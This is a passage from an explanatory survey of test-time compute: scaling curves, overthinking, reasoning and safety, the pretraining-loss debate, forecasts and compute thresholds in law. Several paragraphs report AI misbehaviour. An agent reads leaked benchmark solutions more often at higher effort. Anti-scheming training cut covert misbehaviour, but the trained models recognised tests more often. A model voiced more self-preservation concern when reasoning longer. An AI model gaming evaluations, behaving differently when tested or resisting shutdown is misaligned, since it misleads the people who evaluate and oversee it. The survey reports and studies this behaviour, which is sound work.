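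Some of this comes from models taking on larger tasks rather than from paying more for the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring cost as a fraction of what a person would charge. If an agent does both a one-hour job and a ten-hour job for 10% of the human price, the second takes more compute only because there is more work to do. Redwood Research uses "inference scaling" to mean getting better results by paying more for the same job, such as 20% or 50% of the human price. This matters for Ord's worry about cost, because a model that takes on longer jobs at the same fraction of the human price is not becoming less competitive with human workers.

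AISI's results probably contain both effects. The fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time the task takes a human, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task seven times longer needs about four to seven times as many tokens. The token budget grew 20-fold, which leaves room for exploration and second attempts as well as the longer work itself.

If performance is still rising when the tokens run out, a single benchmark score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI therefore wants evaluators to report performance as a curve over compute, and Noam Brown also argued for curves in June 2026. Comparisons between models depend on the token budget too. Newer models gained more from extra tokens, so the trend in cyber time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The practical objection to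 curves is that long runs are expensive, and AISI has not yet established whether cheap runs can be used to predict their results.

### Going beyond the budgets used in training

A model trained on reasoning chains of up to 100,000 tokens might stop improving at about that length, or it might make good use of a million. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) calls the second case compute extrapolation. Tillman defines N as the amount of compute per task for which tasks using N or less account for 99% of all training compute. He chose this boundary so that a few unusually long training tasks wouldn't distort the measure. A model extrapolates if the same method keeps improving its results well beyond N.

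Tillman describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. For the slope, he fits a curve f to results below N and compares it with what happens above. At a larger budget C, the slope is the number p for which

performance = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)].

If the fitted curve rises from 50 points at N to a projected 60 at 10N, but the model scores 57 at 10N, p is 0.7. A p of 1 means the earlier trend continues, and a p of 0 means the extra compute adds nothing.

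Tillman thinks o1 and R1 probably lacked this ability and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Earlier evidence fits his view of R1. R1's first version improved suddenly when DeepSeek doubled the length limit during training, and adding "Wait" to make a distilled R1 model keep reasoning did not change its average score. The second result is weaker evidence because the distilled model learned from R1's text rather than through its own reinforcement learning.

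AISI's agents, by contrast, were often still improving after 10 million tokens. They appear to be extrapolating beyond the compute used per task in training, but outsiders can't confirm this because developers don't publish that figure. Replacing earlier steps with summaries also helped the agents continue, so the model's training may not fully explain the improvement.

### Where more reasoning stops helping

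Reasoning models waste compute on easy questions. Xingyu Chen and colleagues reported an early example in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, where Alibaba's QwQ worked out the sum in the title 13 times. Current models still have the problem. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, at different effort settings. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting could cost 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna took 21.5 steps on easy command-line tasks, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

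Average scores mostly rose with effort, but models at higher settings also failed some tasks they had solved at lower ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high on TerminalBench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, leaving 73 of 89 solved. Chance alone could produce these losses. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task at either setting would, on average, pass at the first and fail at the second on 9% of tasks, or about eight of 89. Sun and colleagues checked a set with four runs per task and found that such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. However, their paper also cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

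Some published test-time scaling curves may partly measure how hard a model looks for a leaked answer. SWE-Bench Pro gives agents a software project to repair, and the project's stored history can contain the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. In the original version, that increase in effort raised its score by 16 points, to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both effort levels. However, the sample had only 44 tasks, and other models, including Kimi K3, still gained from extra effort in the corrected version.

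The best-known negative result on hard problems is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They used puzzles that can be enlarged one step at a time, such as the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. Reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, beat ordinary models at medium sizes, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less, although they had not reached their token limit. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not prevent this failure.

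Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test mistook limits on output length for failures of reasoning. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out within their output limits, yet they could write a short program that generated them. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, and Apple had counted failure on them as an error. This objection is decisive for those puzzles, but output limits explain only part of the Hanoi result, because the models were already failing at around ten disks, where the solution has 1,023 moves and fits easily within the limit.

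Later work suggests that success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, rather than collapsing suddenly. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five distilled R1 models tasks such as adding up a list of n numbers. Apart from a floor due to lucky guesses, the chance of success fell roughly as exp(−n/ν), where ν is the length at which it drops to about 37% of its starting value. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and 364 for the largest (70 billion).

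If each number carries a small, independent risk of error, the two values would correspond to error rates of about 3.7% and 0.3% per number. Long tasks would then fail because small risks accumulate, and a model that makes fewer mistakes, or catches them, could go much further. The study covers only small, older models on artificial tasks. It also counted a chain as wrong if it was unfinished after 75,000 tokens, so part of Lawsen's objection applies here too.

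Neither study establishes a limit on current systems. McFadyen and colleagues note that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed all of AISI's 20-hour network attack. Agents like this can use tools and detect when a step has failed, which the models in the puzzle studies could not do.

Longer reasoning can also make answers to simple questions worse. A team led by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant calculations, and asked how many fruits they had (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*). Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned longer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five distractions.

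The R1 figure should be read with caution because it comes from sampling five answers per question and ranking them by length, and a model may write more when its answer is already going wrong. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 did not show the drop, though Opus 4 did. They found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and on one version of the task OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning. All these models are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the possibility that longer reasoning makes results worse.

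Longer reasoning can still lower scores. *CaveBench* (2026) asks models to infer physical causes from images. On the same 200 questions, higher effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The model may attend to more details, misread some of them and then reason from the mistakes. Longer reasoning also can't supply visual details that a model missed. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), another visual test, GPT-5.5 improved only from 2.4% to 10.6% at nearly 100 times the cost, and Claude Fable 5 gained nothing at 31 times the cost.

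### Safety as a return on reasoning

Developers also hope that reasoning will make models safer. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment with its o-series models. This method trains a model to recall written safety rules in its chain of thought and apply them before answering. In its o1 announcement, OpenAI reported that o1-preview responded safely to 93.4% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) and difficult cases in a test set, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. o1-preview also complied slightly more often with harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

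OpenAI and Apollo Research later applied the method to covert misbehaviour, such as withholding information, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The rate in o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, which may account for some of the improvement. These comparisons are between differently trained models, so they do not show that a given model becomes safer when it thinks for longer.

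In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how long the models reasoned. In many settings, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as reasoning time increased, without any training against those attacks. The main exception was requests where the rules themselves were ambiguous. Longer reasoning did not help there because a model can't work out what its developer left unclear. Some attacks also succeeded by making the model reason less or reason unproductively.

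Tong Wu and colleagues found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) that open models also resisted some attacks better with more reasoning when only the final answer was judged. If an attacker could read the chain of thought, longer reasoning made the models less secure, because each additional step could reveal something harmful or confidential. The risk is even greater for an agent that acts during its reasoning, before any check on the final answer.

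Longer reasoning can also bring out tendencies that short answers do not show. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for self-preservation when it reasoned longer, while other models showed different patterns. These were answers to test questions, so they do not establish that the model would act to preserve itself.

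## What it means for AI forecasts and compute-based regulation

### Did pretraining hit a wall?

In November 2024, two months after o1 appeared, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had long argued for scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining in its existing form would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Many commentators concluded that pretraining had hit a wall and that reasoning would replace it, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that there was no wall.

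The evidence was mostly second-hand accounts of unreleased models. "Wall" could also mean either that larger runs no longer made models better at predicting text, or that they did but this no longer made the models more useful. Telling which was true requires data on pretraining loss, which the leading developers kept secret for another two years.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Give the model a text it has not seen, look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

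loss = −(1/n) · (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n).

Researchers also call this log-perplexity. At a loss of 0.91, a model typically assigns the correct token a probability of e^−0.91, or about 40%. At a loss of 0.76, the probability is about 47%.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

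The claim that pretraining had hit a wall fairly describes OpenAI's models up to late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast (METR's range is four to ten times). The fit rests on few points, since OpenAI published data for only 13 models and METR left out an unreleased one.

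Some of the bend could come from the measurement. OpenAI tested on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz notes that Toby Ord suspects an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects any average per token. Another possible explanation comes from gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the wall was the result of one company's engineering problems. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's curve also ends in a steep drop, for an unreleased model from November 2026 that scored well above Anthropic's best public model.

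Loss also misses a great deal. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article, gives the figures in the table for four OpenAI models. AECI is Anthropic's internal index of capability across many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. The gain came from both reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it makes useful, and the index can't separate their effects. GPT-4.5, previously called Orion, had no reasoning training, but its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, more than a year's progress at the pre-2026 rate, and it scored 10 points higher. Larger pretraining runs therefore still improved models, though o1 had already gained more through reinforcement learning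 and longer reasoning. Kaplan's comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also shows scores rising, from 130 to 133 to 140, with nearly identical losses.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index scores come from different evaluation settings and that the two companies measure loss on different data. But these differences can't easily explain the 22-point gap at equal loss or the 10 points GPT-4.5 gained without reasoning. Developers seem able to advance pretraining and reasoning separately, whereas the wall story treated them as successive eras.

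METR also found that loss broke its trend in 2026 but broad capability indices did not speed up to match. To explain the gap, METR researchers have since hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss is measured one token at a time, so it would not capture that ability at all.

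### Forecasting with two kinds of scaling

Reasoning models visibly changed the trend lines that forecasters use. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the earlier acceleration. The acceleration may be hard to date from so few data points.

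The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its timing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and visible reasoning all arrived within months of one another. One of its four metrics, based on a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of work.

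Forecasts depend on whether this was a lasting change in speed or a step that each developer takes once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous series begun in 2024, splits the index by company and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, with the rate of progress roughly doubling at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help build the next model, but nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the same speed-up from reasoning models, arriving later. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts because help from agents could compound, unlike the gain from adopting reinforcement learning.

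In 2025 Epoch AI gave a reason to expect the boost to fade. Reinforcement learning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that o1's reinforcement learning compute was probably less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. For R1-Zero, the share was about a fifth. Starting from a tenth, one more tenfold increase brings reinforcement learning level with pretraining, and after that it can grow only about as fast as a company's total compute. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* concluded that if the boost stopped there, it would only bring the older trend forward by less than a year.

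Ord added a second reason in October 2025, based on o1's two scatter plots. The same rise in accuracy took about 100 times more test-time compute or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, which is twice as many orders of magnitude. If that ratio held, developers would soon be unable to afford further increases in reinforcement learning, and further gains would come mainly from longer reasoning, which users pay for with every query. The estimate depends on one model, one exam and plots without numbers on their axes.

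The slowdown has not arrived. *METR Time Horizons* reports an updated doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, down from seven, and the broad indices stayed on their faster trend in 2026. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* rejects the explanation that users are paying ever more for each task, so forecasters don't have to assume it.

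Epoch AI's arithmetic still holds, because one part of a budget can't grow faster than the whole for long. But it concerned the supply of compute, and Kaplan now attributes most recent progress to better algorithms. Ord's estimate also still stands. If reinforcement learning does scale poorly, a sensible developer would return to pretraining, and OpenAI's loss began to fall again within months. Without figures for how much each kind of training contributed in 2026, nobody outside the companies can tell how accurate Ord's ratio still is.

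### The inference overhang

Forecasts of a sudden takeoff, in which AI systems quickly go from matching human workers to transforming the economy, often rely on an inference overhang. This means that a company that has just trained a human-level model can immediately use its training hardware to run a very large number of copies.

A rough calculation shows the scale. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so a cluster that trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days could have that model write about 60 trillion tokens in the next 100, or 600 billion a day. If a digital worker gets through 1 million tokens a day, that is 600,000 workers. (The real number would be lower, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text.)

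Test-time compute changes the result because the same hardware can either run many copies of a model or let fewer copies think longer. If the model needs 100 million tokens for each day's work to reach human level, the cluster supports 6,000 AI workers. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if the first human-level systems need expensive reasoning, they may cost more than the people they could replace, and their early effect on the world will be smaller and more gradual.

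Expensive early use could also concentrate the benefits among developers. A developer can run its model at cost and use it on its most valuable problem, probably AI research, while most customers are priced out. How long this lasts depends on how fast prices fall. The cost of matching o3's best result on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands in under two years. If other abilities follow a similar path, high prices would give governments a short delay, and the overhang would return as soon as the same work took fewer tokens.

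### Ord's two branches

Ord's wider argument is that the effect on governance depends on where the extra inference takes place.

If users can buy more capability during deployment by paying for more compute, the weights (the file of trained parameters) matter less on their own. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, still needs a lot of hardware to get its best performance. Access also becomes unequal in a new way, because richer customers can buy better answers from the same model. For most of the chatbot era, a modest subscription bought nearly the best model available. Inference can also run in many smaller data centres, so governments can't monitor it by watching a few giant sites. Training-compute thresholds become a poor guide to capability, since a model below the threshold can perform like one above it if the user pays for enough inference.

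These conclusions weaken or reverse when the developer does the extra inference during training. The developer lets a model reason at great length on hard problems, or sample thousands of attempts, and keeps the results that pass a check. It then trains the next model to reach those results with much less reasoning. With the same long budget, that model can solve harder problems, and the developer uses its results to train a third. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, with a network that imitated the output of its own search and then guided a stronger search. Ord calls the general scheme iterated distillation and amplification. STaR, which repeatedly kept successful reasoning and trained on it, was an early version for language models.

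When a developer trains a model on the output of long reasoning runs, it spends the compute for those runs once, and the weights keep the benefit. Anyone who obtains the weights gets that benefit without repeating the runs, so open release and theft matter as much as before. A company can go through several rounds of this before releasing anything, so the public may know little about the strongest models. A compute threshold could still work, but only if the law counts the compute that generated the training data. It is unclear how far this process can go, because each round needs problems with checkable answers, and a faulty checker would pass its mistakes on to every later model.

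Developers already use test-time compute to produce training material for new models. For Microsoft's Phi-4, generating synthetic data (training text written by another model) took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI, which calls the case extreme. Kimi K2's developers used models to build training environments, including the tools, tasks and grading criteria. Test-time compute used this way is training compute, even if a company classifies it differently.

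### What the thresholds count

The European Union and two American states use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOPs) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Reinforcement learning | Included | Included by name | Follows California |
| Synthetic data generation | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
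| Compute used after deployment | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Under an explanatory recital, the count includes compute used for methods intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This wording is broad enough to cover reinforcement learning. California counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Its heaviest duties, like New York's, fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

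These laws count every FLOP equally, although reasoning training has added far more capability per FLOP than pretraining. In Epoch AI's comparison, o1 took only slightly more compute than GPT-4o but scored 77% on graduate-level science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%. Distillation creates another gap because regulators typically count the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher. A developer could therefore train a large model above the threshold, keep it private, and release a distilled version that falls below it.

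### Are the thresholds still useful?

Ruiloba Portilla published a defence of training-compute thresholds in August 2026. He estimates that a model trained with a tenth as much compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up the difference, and that the gains from extra inference eventually plateau. A model trained with 10^25 FLOPs could therefore match one trained with 10^26 only by using far more compute per answer, and could not match much larger models however much it used.

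The figures are slightly inconsistent. The token counts given for the comparison, 111,300 and 1.6 million, differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is close to the factor of 15 that Jones measured in Hex. The discrepancy hardly matters over one order of magnitude of training, but over two, if the rate stayed constant, it would be the difference between a 200-fold and a 600-fold increase in inference.

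The defence is stronger for mass-market products than for a single dangerous use. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 3 × 10^17 FLOPs to write 1.6 million tokens, so it could do this about 30 million times before using 10^25 FLOPs. A 14-fold or 25-fold increase in inference compute matters to a company with millions of customers, but less to an attacker who needs it only once, for one target. The plateau also depends on the task. AISI found that models were still improving at simulated network attacks after tens of millions of tokens.

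Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish has said that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Many of the year's strongest models may therefore fall below the threshold that California and New York set to identify frontier models.

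This comes mostly from algorithmic progress, which makes the same training compute produce a better model. It costs the user nothing extra per answer, so an exchange rate between training and inference doesn't apply to it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, nearly doubling every year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOPs, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the rate for frontier models could be quite different.

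A fixed threshold can therefore go out of date even if Ruiloba Portilla is right that inference is an inefficient substitute for training. The effects of algorithmic progress and longer reasoning overlap, because better reinforcement learning is an algorithmic improvement that improves performance through longer reasoning.

Lowering the training-compute threshold is the simplest fix. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June, even though the change might cover more of its own models than its competitors'. At Patel and Han's rate, a tenfold cut would offset less than four years of progress. It would also not address users who buy more inference.

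Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of FLOPs, loss reflects algorithmic progress in pretraining. Kaplan objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Under a limit on loss, for example, GPT-4o and o3 would have counted as practically the same model. Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift the number by changing its training mix or the format of the test, and that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

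Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how the company divides its compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants AI's share of development work and monitoring to get at least as much attention as performance scores. Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but their results depend on the token budget, so a rule based on them would have to specify one. These tests also come after training, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts.

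That is the main reason Epoch AI would keep compute as a first filter, followed by evaluations. Epoch AI also suggests regulating whole companies or particular applications. Company-level rules work best for distillation and private intermediate models, because they apply regardless of which training run produced the capability. But they would miss a small firm that builds something dangerous from an open model.

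International agreements have fewer alternatives to compute-based rules, because a government can't easily test a model that another country is hiding, but it can look for large clusters of chips. backslashN worries that frontier models trained with under 10^26 FLOPs undermine Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances and monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that a claim about "most" Claude models leaves room for the largest to have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, and that with 2026's improvements the same result would take about 10^26. If those guesses are right, verification could still work for now, but each further gain in efficiency means inspectors have to find more clusters.
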